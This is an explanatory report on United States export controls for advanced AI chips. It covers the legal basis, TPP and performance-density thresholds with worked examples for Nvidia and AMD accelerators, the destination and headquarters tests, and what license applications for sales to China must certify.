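# Export controls on AI chips: what companies must disclose, and the risks of relying on one chip supplier

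## What the chip controls are and who has to follow them

United States export controls on AI chips are federal rules that limit where advanced processors may go and who may use them. They work largely by requiring companies to disclose information. A company that wants to send such chips to China needs a license, which is government permission for a particular shipment. To get one, it must tell the government what the chip can do, who will receive it and, more recently, how many it has sold at home. Since November 2026, many sales to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries have also required a license. A few companies hold much of this information because few design or make such chips. One of them, Nvidia of California, sells the most.

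The controlled chips are accelerators, processors built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Running an AI model consists mostly of simple multiplications, and an accelerator does many thousands of them at once, while an ordinary processor handles a few streams of instructions very fast. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), which began as chips for video games, and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) do the same job. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, using large amounts of data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justifies controlling the hardware on the grounds that training the most advanced models takes large clusters of these chips, and that leading developers had raised the computing power behind their largest models by many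 orders of magnitude in a decade. Unlike a trained model, which is a file, a chip is a physical object that somebody has to make, ship and plug in, so a regulator can ask questions at several points.

### The law and the three kinds of movement

The legal authority for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which the president signed that August as part of the annual defense bill. ECRA lets the government keep a list of controlled items, forbid their unauthorized export and require licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. ECRA also lets BIS skip the notice and public comment that usually come before a federal regulation, so companies can face new obligations as soon as a rule is published.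 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), for example, took effect on the day of its publication.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines the three relevant kinds of movement. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within a single foreign country, so a chip can undergo one without leaving its building. A stopover does not change the destination, so a crate shipped from California to China by way of Singapore is an export to China.

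An item is "subject to the EAR" if BIS has jurisdiction over it. Whether moving it requires a license depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. Most ordinary goods in the United States are subject to the EAR but go abroad without a license.

### One chip, from design to use

A company in California might design an AI accelerator and send the finished design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. For most advanced AI chips, that foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. The regulations count design files as technology, so the company becomes an exporter when it sends them, before any chip exists. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export".

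The foundry prints copies of the circuit on silicon wafers. A packager then cuts up the wafers, mounts the pieces alongside fast memory and tests the result. TSMC does some of the packaging itself, and specialist firms do the rest. The foundry is the reexporter if the wafers cross a border on the way to the packager. A change of hands within Taiwan may be an in-country transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave foundries and packagers their own checking duties, because they see designs from customers all over the world and may be the first to notice that a chip is controlled.

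A server maker then fits several accelerators into a computer. The control list covers these computers as well as bare chips, so the rules still apply after assembly. Shipping a server to Norway from a plant in Texas is an export, while shipping it there from a plant in Taiwan is a reexport. The party responsible depends on the route, even for identical servers.

The server ends up in a data center, whose operator moves nothing while the server stays in its rack. The operator becomes a reexporter if it sells the server to a buyer in another country, and a transferor if it sells to a buyer in the same country. Suppliers will also want detailed information about the operator before they ship. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide for the industry, describes data centers, their customers and their suppliers as carrying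 out due diligence in exchange for access to controlled technology.

The AI developer is last in the supply chain, and it often rents computing power over a network without ever handling a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). For years, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this gap by requiring a license to send chips to a data center that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.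 An operator that takes on such customers later also needs a license, and according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies even if the operator had no part in the original sale.

The duty to comply applies wherever the chip goes, so it covers many companies with no office in the United States. ECRA authorizes officials to investigate abroad, to require information from people there, and to check a buyer before licensing and again after shipment. BIS commits to respecting the host country's laws as far as possible in this work. In practice, it therefore relies heavily on what companies report.

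### How US rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

The US Bureau of Industry and Security claims jurisdiction over everything located in the United States, over US-origin items anywhere, and over foreign goods that contain enough controlled American content (for most destinations, more than a quarter of the product's value). A chip made in Taiwan and installed in Mexico can fall outside all three categories, but the foreign direct product rule still brings it under US jurisdiction.

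The rule has a separate version for advanced computing, with one test for how the chip came about and another for where it is going. A listed accelerator passes the first test in either of two ways:

- It is the "direct product" of certain controlled American technology or software, for example the software that engineers use to lay out circuits.
- It comes from a plant that is itself the direct product of listed US technology or software, or in which a "major component" is. A major component is any equipment essential to production, and testing equipment counts.

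The second way covers practically every advanced accelerator, no matter who designed it. A chip qualifies if even one essential machine on its production line is American-derived, and every leading foundry uses American machines.

Before January 2025, the destination test covered only chips bound for particular groups of countries, with some exceptions, as Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains. It now covers chips bound for any location worldwide, so every sale meets it. Morrison Foerster call it a major development that BIS kept this worldwide reach in November 2026 while discarding most of the rule that had introduced it. The buyer in Norway may still need no license, but BIS has authority over the chip from the start and does not have to establish it again when the chip turns up somewhere else.

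Companies further down the supply chain, such as server makers, cannot tell by looking at a chip which machines produced it. BIS therefore publishes a model certificate in which a supplier states that an item would be subject to the EAR if a later sale came within one of these rules. The certificate is optional, and BIS does not consider it a sufficient check on its own. Even so, a company may have to rely on its supplier's word to decide whether the EAR applies.

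### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the first set of controls on October 7, 2022, covering advanced chips, computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the performance limits and extended the controls to more destinations. From November 17, 2023, it also required a license for deliveries anywhere in the world to companies based in a country of concern or with a parent based there.

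The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. This rule would have required a license to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, to any country, with easier terms for trusted destinations and buyers. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, around when companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

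The Diffusion Rule's text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, which caused confusion. The rule had moved the older headquarters test into a new part of the regulations, and companies asked whether the test had lapsed with the rest of the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 31, 2026) that the test still applied.

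Meanwhile, the US had loosened its policy on sales to China. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip there, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. In January 2026, BIS carried this out by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of that class or below. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, while reexports, exports from abroad and in-country transfers remain under the presumption of denial. An H200 shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai will therefore probably be refused, but it has a chance if it first goes to the United States for independent testing.

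The most recent change took effect on November 19, 2026. It extended the controls to remote access and formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. It also added a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk of diversion (resale or smuggling to users who could not have bought the chips openly). Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the five-country requirement if the seller files reports. The rule uses "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "AI" because an executive order changed the government's term. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS issued it and has to administer it.

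### What the controls are for, and the case against them

The government's stated purpose has changed little across two administrations. It is to keep foreign militaries and intelligence services, especially China's, from using American computing power to develop weapons, run cyber operations and, in the earlier rules, conduct mass surveillance. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, gives a strict version of this aim in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that the best American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy."

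The main objection to refusing sales is that it costs American companies revenue and encourages foreign customers to build on somebody else's technology. The government has made this argument too. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that President Trump defended the H200 decision on the grounds of jobs and manufacturing. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." Both sides can cite ECRA, which treats technological leadership as a national security interest and tells the government to keep evaluating how export controls affect it. Much of the disagreement is therefore empirical and depends on how many chips China could obtain or make without American sales, and on how much American firms lose by forgoing those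 sales.

To review an H200 application, BIS wants to know how many units the seller has shipped to American customers, whether a Chinese order would delay an American one or take up foundry capacity, and which foreign companies will use the chips remotely. The rule requires an independent laboratory to check the chip's performance, but companies hold most of the other information. The seller has records of its orders and delivery times, and TSMC and the customer hold some of the rest.

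Nvidia is so far ahead of other accelerator sellers that its supply figures come close to describing the whole market. BIS therefore has little to check them against, whereas it could compare firms' accounts if several of similar size sold accelerators. Nvidia also earns more if its figures show ample supply, though this does not imply that it misreports. BIS says it will routinely verify what applicants certify, by any methods it considers appropriate, but many of those methods begin with asking the same company for more records. So many AI developers and foreign governments also build on Nvidia's chips that a licensing decision about a single product can change what a whole country is able to buy.

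## Working out whether a chip needs a license

An exporter works out whether an accelerator needs a license by checking, in order, the chip's classification, the destination, the headquarters of the buyer's ultimate parent, the end use, and whether an exception applies. If the chip is on the control list, the destination, the parent company or the end use can each trigger a license requirement alone. The same chip may therefore need a license for one buyer in Norway but not for another, if their parent companies or end uses differ.

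### Classifying the chip

The US control list gives each type of controlled item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced chips fall under 3A090. The computers, assemblies and components that contain them fall under 4A090, according to Cleary Gottlieb. Some servers that already have another ECCN, often because they encrypt data, go into special ".z" paragraphs. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that .z items also count as advanced computing items, so classifying a server as encryption equipment does not avoid the controls on those items.

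Two measures decide whether a processor belongs in 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined both in the version of the entry that it published in February 2025. The main one is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Datasheets count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. A datasheet figure therefore already includes the doubling. Bit length is the number of bits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. Chips usually perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length keeps the formats roughly comparable. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion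 at 16 bits both give 4,800 TPP. If a chip's formats give different totals, the highest one counts.

The rate is a theoretical maximum. BIS generally uses the highest rate the manufacturer advertises, even if no real program reaches it. Many accelerators can skip some of the zeros in a "sparse" grid of numbers, and manufacturers often advertise the resulting speed, but TPP uses the lower rate for "dense" grids, where the chip does all the arithmetic.

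The other measure shows how tightly a designer has packed that performance:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

A die is a single piece of silicon. The applicable area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that leading foundries use. The thresholds combine the two measures:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
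| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip's classification also depends on whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centers. If the maker did neither, a chip with a TPP below 4,800 falls outside both paragraphs, whatever its performance density. BIS wrote this exclusion with products such as gaming cards in mind, and under it two chips with the same TPP and performance density can be classified differently.

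### Four chips worked through

Nvidia's datasheet lists the large-server version of the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. TPP is calculated from the dense figure, which is half that, or 1,979 trillion. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 threshold, so the H100 is a 3A090.a chip. Dividing the TPP by the die area of 814 square millimeters gives a performance density of about 19.4.

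The density thresholds cover designs that TPP alone would miss. If Nvidia split the H100 design into five smaller chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,200, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would still fall under 3A090.a. Lowering density by spreading performance over more silicon is expensive. A data center chip with a TPP of 4,700 falls outside both 3A090.a and 3A090.b only if its density is below 1.6, which takes more than 2,900 square millimeters of advanced silicon, about the area of three and a half H100 dies.

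For sales to China there is another pair of limits, which the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in January 2026. They have no bearing on whether a chip needs a license, only on whether an application can get case-by-case review. The chip's TPP must be below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). DRAM is the working memory that holds a model's weights while the chip uses them:

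Total DRAM bandwidth = the sum of the data rates between the processor and all its DRAM chips

Total memory bandwidth includes high-bandwidth memory in the processor's package and separate memory chips on the board. It excludes memory that the processor reaches over its links to other chips, if the exporter counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth. An H200, for example, has six stacks of memory at about 800 GB/s each, or 4,800 GB/s in all.

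These are the results for four data center chips, using their makers' published specifications:

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both January 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

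The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so the two have the same TPP. The B200's TPP is 36,000, far over both limits. The chip can compute with 4-bit numbers at twice its 8-bit rate, but TPP multiplies the rate by the bit length, so the result is the same for both.

The MI325X is 81 points, or 0.4%, below the TPP limit. AMD lists its peak clock speed as 2,100 megahertz, and a rise of about 8 megahertz would put it over, so AMD has almost no room to make the chip faster. BIS seems to have set the limit just above an existing product. The rule names the MI325X and the H200 as examples of chips that qualify, and both were on sale well before the rule came out. Applicants must also explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch, so BIS would know about even a small upgrade.

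### The destination

Morrison Foerster explains that, with the Diffusion Rule gone, the November 2026 rule restored the older license requirements for destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS sorts countries into these groups by type of concern: D:1 is for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for arms embargoes. Many of the countries are not under an embargo, including Saudi Arabia, which is in D:4.

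The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to these countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add more after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS has warned that it may penalize governments that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system.

The exemption for American companies applies only if the ultimate consignee or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore install B200s in a Malaysian data center without a license, as long as the seller files reports, while a Malaysian or French competitor needs a license to do the same. The French company would not need a license under this rule to install the chips in France, because the requirement depends on where the chips go. The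 US government can more easily hold an American parent company to account, but the exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in a fast-growing market.

### The buyer's headquarters

The headquarters test applies if the buyer or its ultimate parent is based in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the chips are going. If a company in Shanghai owns a company in Dublin that owns a data center in Oslo, the data center counts as Chinese for this purpose. In *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, Wise, Leonard and Young (2026) advise exporters to trace who ultimately owns each customer, wherever it operates. Morgan Lewis notes that, under BIS guidance, a buyer's refusal to say where its parent is headquartered is a warning sign.

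Combined with this test, the January 2026 policy produces an odd result. A Chinese company can get case-by-case review for H200s shipped from the United States to Shanghai, but the same chips for its subsidiary in Malaysia still face a presumption of denial.

It was unclear whether the test had lapsed because of how the Diffusion Rule moved it. The rule moved only the part covering ".a" items from section 744.23 of the regulations to section 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide requirement. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, but it did not specifically address the older requirement that had been combined with them. An exporter could read the announcement as suspending both. There was little doubt about ".b" chips, since their version of the test had stayed in section 744.23, so any gap would have been for the most powerful chips.

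On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Its author alleged that the administration had in effect left Chinese companies free to buy the most advanced chips. At about the same time, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that BIS had not completed the notices to Congress that its non-enforcement policy required. BIS published its guidance on Sunday, May 31.

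In the guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that the headquarters requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule's new requirements could not have affected it. A spokesperson said the requirements had "been in place since 2023" (Quartz, 2026). But Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, describes a dispute inside the administration over whether its own policy had opened a gap, and whether companies had used it to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. The article puts the gap at nearly 18 months, although the guidance came only a little over 12 months after the announcement.

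BIS has the stronger legal argument, because in 2025 it had disowned only the "new" requirements. That does not establish whether exporters obtained licenses in the meantime. The guidance also allows "bona fide" data center operators to keep using, storing and servicing chips they already have, until further notice. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* reads this as covering data centers that may have received chips without a valid license. BIS would have had little reason to offer such relief if it were sure that no such chips existed. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS did not define a bona fide operator, and advises operators to reassess their obligations whenever they take on customers or add capacity. The November 2026 rule settled the argument for new sales by restating the headquarters test.

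### The end use and the exceptions

A chip that doesn't need a license under the earlier tests can still need one because of what the buyer plans to do with it. The controls on military-intelligence use and on weapons of mass destruction apply to any item subject to the EAR, including chips too slow to fall under 3A090. The November 2026 control on remote access is also an end-use control and applies above 12,000,000 TPP of computing power.

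These controls depend on what the exporter knows. Morgan Lewis explains that since 1996 "knowledge" has included having reason to know something and being aware that it is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. In July 2025 BIS reached its first settlement on that basis, and the exporter paid $140 million. The requirements that follow from a chip's classification are stricter, because a company that gets the TPP wrong has broken the rule even if it made an honest mistake.

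If a chip needs a license, the exporter's last step is to check for an exception. Two exceptions cover certain advanced chips. Notified Advanced Computing requires the exporter to notify BIS before shipping. Advanced Computing Authorized requires no notification and covers D:1 and D:4 countries that are not also in D:5, as BIS explained in the Federal Register. Both are available for 3A090.b chips meant for data centers, and for 3A090.a chips that are not meant for data centers but have a TPP of 4,800 or more, so an H100 qualifies for neither.

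The Diffusion Rule had added more license exceptions as part of a plan to give trusted buyers large amounts of computing power if they accepted security conditions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* outlines the plan. The November 2026 rule removed several of those exceptions and kept one for chip manufacturing, Advanced Compute Manufacturing. If no exception fits, the exporter has to apply for a license.

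### Asking BIS to classify a chip

Companies may classify their own products. A company that is unsure, or that wants an official answer to show its customers, can send BIS a formal classification request. BIS replies with an ECCN, but the company still has to go through the other steps for every sale.

To classify an accelerator under 3A090, BIS needs its peak speed in each number format, the number of processing units, the area of each logic die, the type of transistor and the intended market. Most of this is in the datasheet if the chip is already on sale, but for an unreleased chip it summarizes the design and the plan for selling it. The speed shows how far the company will be ahead of its rivals. The number formats suggest whether it expects customers to train models or mainly to run them, since very short formats are more useful for running models than for training them. A margin of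 one or two percent below a threshold strongly suggests that the company designed the chip for a restricted market.

Someone who knows a chip's die area and manufacturing process can also estimate how much foundry capacity an order will use, which is one of the things BIS wants to know about sales to China. A standard silicon wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters, so it can hold at most 86 dies the size of the H100's, and fewer in practice because of the round edge and defects.

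A company that asks early whether its chip needs a license can still change the design, but it has only estimates of the chip's performance. The figures are reliable once the chip is finished, but changing the design at that stage means paying for a new set of the masks that print the circuit. Even an answer based on the finished chip can go out of date, because a late decision to advertise a higher clock speed raises the chip's total processing performance (TPP).

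A company that skips the request still gives BIS some of this information when it applies for a license. Applicants must state the total TPP of each item and are encouraged to show their calculation, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. For a server with eight H100s, the total is 126,656.

### How thresholds go wrong

Designers can respond to any fixed limit by making chips that fall just below it. The original 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both fast at arithmetic and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 for China with the same arithmetic speed but links slowed to 400 GB/s. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced those thresholds with today's, which don't depend on links between chips.

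Nvidia then designed a card to fit the new limits. Its RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D for Chinese customers, with some processing units switched off and a TPP of about 4,700. The 4090 D has a performance density of roughly 7.7, so it would be in 3A090.a if Nvidia sold it for data centers, but as a gaming card it is outside 3A090 altogether.

When BIS revised the limits in 2023, it planned to update them at least once a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. But the TPP and density limits in the February 2025 text were the same as those of October 2023. Frequent changes also create a risk for companies, because a chip takes years to develop and the rules may change before they can sell it.

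A more basic weakness is that TPP measures arithmetic, which is often not what limits a chip when it runs a model. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a language model has to read its weights from memory, and for a single user it does little arithmetic with each one. A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100, at 3,350 GB/s, can read all the weights about 48 times a second, so it can produce at most about 48 tokens a second for one user. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market with a TPP just under the 2,400 line, has a bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s and could produce about 57, even though its TPP is only 15% of the H100's. The H100 is faster when it serves many users at once, because each read of the weights serves all of them, and in training, which reuses each weight many times. TPP is therefore a fair guide to a chip's usefulness for training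 but a poor one for some of the work of running models.

The January 2026 bandwidth limit partly corrects this, but only during the review of a license application. Under the February 2025 text of 3A090, a processor's memory bandwidth does not affect its classification. Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory above 2 GB/s per square millimeter when it is sold separately, but not when it is packaged with a chip whose main function is processing. A memory stack can therefore need a license for China when shipped alone but not when packaged with a slow enough processor. BIS eventually restricted the H20, but it had to do so by informing Nvidia directly because the published thresholds did not cover the chip.

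## What a license application must tell the government

An exporter that applies for a license must tell BIS what the chips are, who will handle them and what the buyer will do with them. A seller that wants case-by-case review for China or Macau must also provide evidence about its American business. A hypothetical application to send 75,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company illustrates these requirements. The number is realistic because the Commerce Department approved 75,000 chips for Alibaba between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

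### Filing the application

Exporters apply through SNAP-R, the online filing system of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and attach supporting documents as PDFs. *Part 748* of BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which covers applications, allows only a company or individual in the United States to apply to export from there, and the applicant must control the shipment. The Chinese cloud company therefore can't apply for itself and depends on the seller to present its case.

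The applicant must give the name and address of every party to the deal. The purchaser places the order, an intermediate consignee such as a freight forwarder takes possession in transit, the ultimate consignee receives the chips abroad, and the end user uses them. One company can fill several roles. An applicant unsure whether someone counts as a party should name them and describe what they do. BIS has good reason to look closely at middlemen, who may hold the chips before the buyer does. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) alleges that Nvidia asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its Chinese sales.

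A seller of advanced AI chips must submit a purchase order or an equivalent contract, and BIS will generally license no more than the quantity on it, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748—Unique Application and Submission Requirements*. For most other goods, an exporter can estimate how much it will ship over the life of the license. The chip order can be conditional on approval, but the seller still needs a real customer for all 75,000 chips. If the order is for complete high-performance computers, the end user must also sign a security safeguard plan.

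An importer in China must also obtain an End-User Statement from the country's Ministry of Commerce for computers of any value, and for other goods that need a license and are together worth more than $50,000. The statement lists the end user, end use, quantity and dollar value, and carries the ministry's seal. The seller can apply for a license without the statement but can't ship until it has a copy, so the ministry can block a BIS-approved sale by withholding the statement. The seller must also disclose anything it knows about the end use that contradicts the statement.

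BIS treats the answers on an application as continuing representations, so the seller must promptly report any material change in the order or the facts behind it, even after receiving the license and shipping some of the chips.

### Review by four departments

BIS does not decide alone. Executive Order 12981, from 1995, and part 750 of the EAR allow the Departments of State, Defense and Energy to review any application. If all of them agree with BIS, the review can end once they have sent their recommendations. If they disagree, the case can go through up to three interagency bodies and then to the president:

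| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS examines the application and refers it to the other departments | 9 | 9 |
| The departments send their recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| The chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department that objects appeals | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department that objects appeals | 5 | 74 |
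| The Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department that objects appeals to the president | 5 | 90 |

The Operating Committee consists of officials from the four departments. Its chair comes from Commerce and, for most goods, can overrule the majority. Assistant secretaries sit on the Advisory Committee, and cabinet members sit on the Review Board. Both bodies decide by majority vote. A department that misses its 30-day deadline counts as having no objection.

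BIS must settle a case or send it to the president within 90 days. That limit does not count the time BIS spends checking the buyer abroad, consulting another government or waiting for answers under a delay the applicant has accepted, so a case can stay open far longer than 90 days without anyone missing a deadline.

BIS can approve or deny an application in whole or in part, or return it without action, for example if documents are missing. Before denying an application, it must give its reasons and allow the applicant 20 days to respond. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reports that Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent and that BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries.

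A license can also carry conditions. BIS may limit who can use the chips, forbid resale, or require the seller to report deliveries. The seller must inform the parties bound by these conditions in writing. Nvidia said its approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes."

### The January 2026 certifications

To get case-by-case review of a sale to China or Macau, the seller must certify everything in this table. The rule doesn't specify how to check these certifications, so the last column lists checks that BIS could make.

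| What the seller must supply | Who holds the facts | How BIS could check |
|---|---|---|
| Units shipped to US customers for use in the United States | Seller, server makers and US customers | Compare sales records with customs data and customers' inventories |
| Performance and power figures, and reasons for any changes | Seller | Read older datasheets and test chips |
| Evidence that US orders will not be late | Seller and its US customers | Inspect the order book and ask customers how long they have waited |
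| Evidence that foundry capacity will not move away from US needs | Foundry and seller | Compare the foundry's production plans before and after the order |
| Evidence that exports stay within the 50% cap | Seller and any other exporters of the chip | Add up export filings |
| Confirmation that no military, weapons or blacklisted user is involved | Buyer and buyer's customers | Use intelligence and ownership records |
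| The buyer's customer checks and physical security | Buyer | Visit the site and try out the procedures |
| A list of remote end users | Buyer | Compare the list with invoices and access logs |
| Assurances about trained models | Buyer and buyer's customers | Audit transfers, if the buyer allows it |
| The name of an independent laboratory, and its results | Laboratory | Look into the laboratory's ownership and retest a sample |

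A seller that provides none of this faces a presumption of denial. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also accepts a commitment to submit the certification later, but before export. That wording would allow BIS to approve a sale before it has seen the evidence.

### American sales and the 50% cap

The cap compares how much computing power has gone to China and Macau with how much the seller has shipped to American customers for use at home:

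TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to US customers

One H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 75,000 have about 1.19 billion. Shipments to American customers must therefore total at least 2.37 billion TPP, or 150,000 H200s. The requirement is higher if the seller has already exported H200s to China or Macau, because the cap applies to all exports of the chip there, not to each order separately. If 100,000 had already been shipped, the new order would bring the total to 175,000, and American shipments would have to total at least 350,000.

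Only the product that the seller wants to export counts toward the American total. The rule identifies a product by its memory and links as well as its TPP, so a seller of H200s apparently can't count H100s, even though the two have the same TPP. Blackwell chips don't count either. The total runs from the first commercial shipment to the date of the application and includes chips that customers have since retired. As American customers move to newer models, the H200 total will stop growing, and so will the number of H200s that the seller can send to China.

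The calculation is simple, but the seller may not know the American figure exactly. Suppose Nvidia sells chips to a server maker in Taiwan, which sells the servers to an American cloud company, and the cloud company installs some of them in Ireland. Nvidia's records show a sale to Taiwan. The cloud company knows how many of the chips ended up in the United States, so Nvidia has to get the number from that company or estimate it. A server maker that applies for its own license has a harder problem, because it would need to know how many of the same chips every other exporter had sent to China.

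Besides TPP and memory bandwidth, the seller has to give the chip's bandwidth over links to other chips and devices, the amount of memory in the package and the maximum power draw. For an H200, Nvidia's published figures are about 1,028 GB/s, 141 gigabytes and 700 watts.

BIS could use the power figure to check the buyer's claims. At full load, 75,000 H200s draw 52.5 megawatts before counting cooling and the rest of each server. If the buyer describes a data center with a 20-megawatt connection, most of the chips must be going somewhere else.

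### Supply and foundry capacity

The seller must certify that the exports won't delay any American order beyond normal lead times. This covers all of the seller's advanced chips, so a late B200 order could count against an application to export H200s. It also covers orders that the seller hasn't received yet.

The certification on foundry capacity is harder to prove. A wafer has room for at most 86 dies of this size, so 75,000 H200s take at least 873 wafers, and more because some dies are defective. If the seller already has the chips in a warehouse, it needs no new wafers and can easily make the certification. If it has to order new ones, it must show that TSMC would not otherwise have used that capacity to make similar or better chips for American customers. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips on closely related processes, so it could plausibly have used the capacity to make Blackwell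 chips for those customers.

BIS could ask TSMC for its production plans, but it would still have to judge what would have happened without the Chinese order. Nvidia and TSMC would probably supply most of the evidence for that judgment, and both profit from the sale.

The foundry certification also does not cover high-bandwidth memory, which other companies make. The order would use 450,000 stacks of it, enough for about 56,000 B200s at eight stacks each. A memory shortage would matter under the rule only if it delayed an American customer's order.

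### The buyer and its customers

The seller knows much less about what happens inside the buyer's data center, but it must describe the site's physical security and obtain an account of the buyer's know-your-customer checks, which are supposed to keep military and blacklisted users from reaching the chips remotely. If the buyer rents out computing capacity, the seller must also verify that the buyer meets the rule's limits on users and trained models. The rule lets the seller do this "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary," so in practice the seller may ask the buyer and certify the answer.

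The list of remote end users must include any intended user that is in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela, or that has its headquarters or ultimate parent there. A Chinese cloud company would have to list nearly all its customers. A company that rents chips by the hour gains and loses customers every day, so its list will soon be out of date. BIS can look up the names the buyer supplies, but to find missing ones it would need the buyer's invoices or access logs, which are in China.

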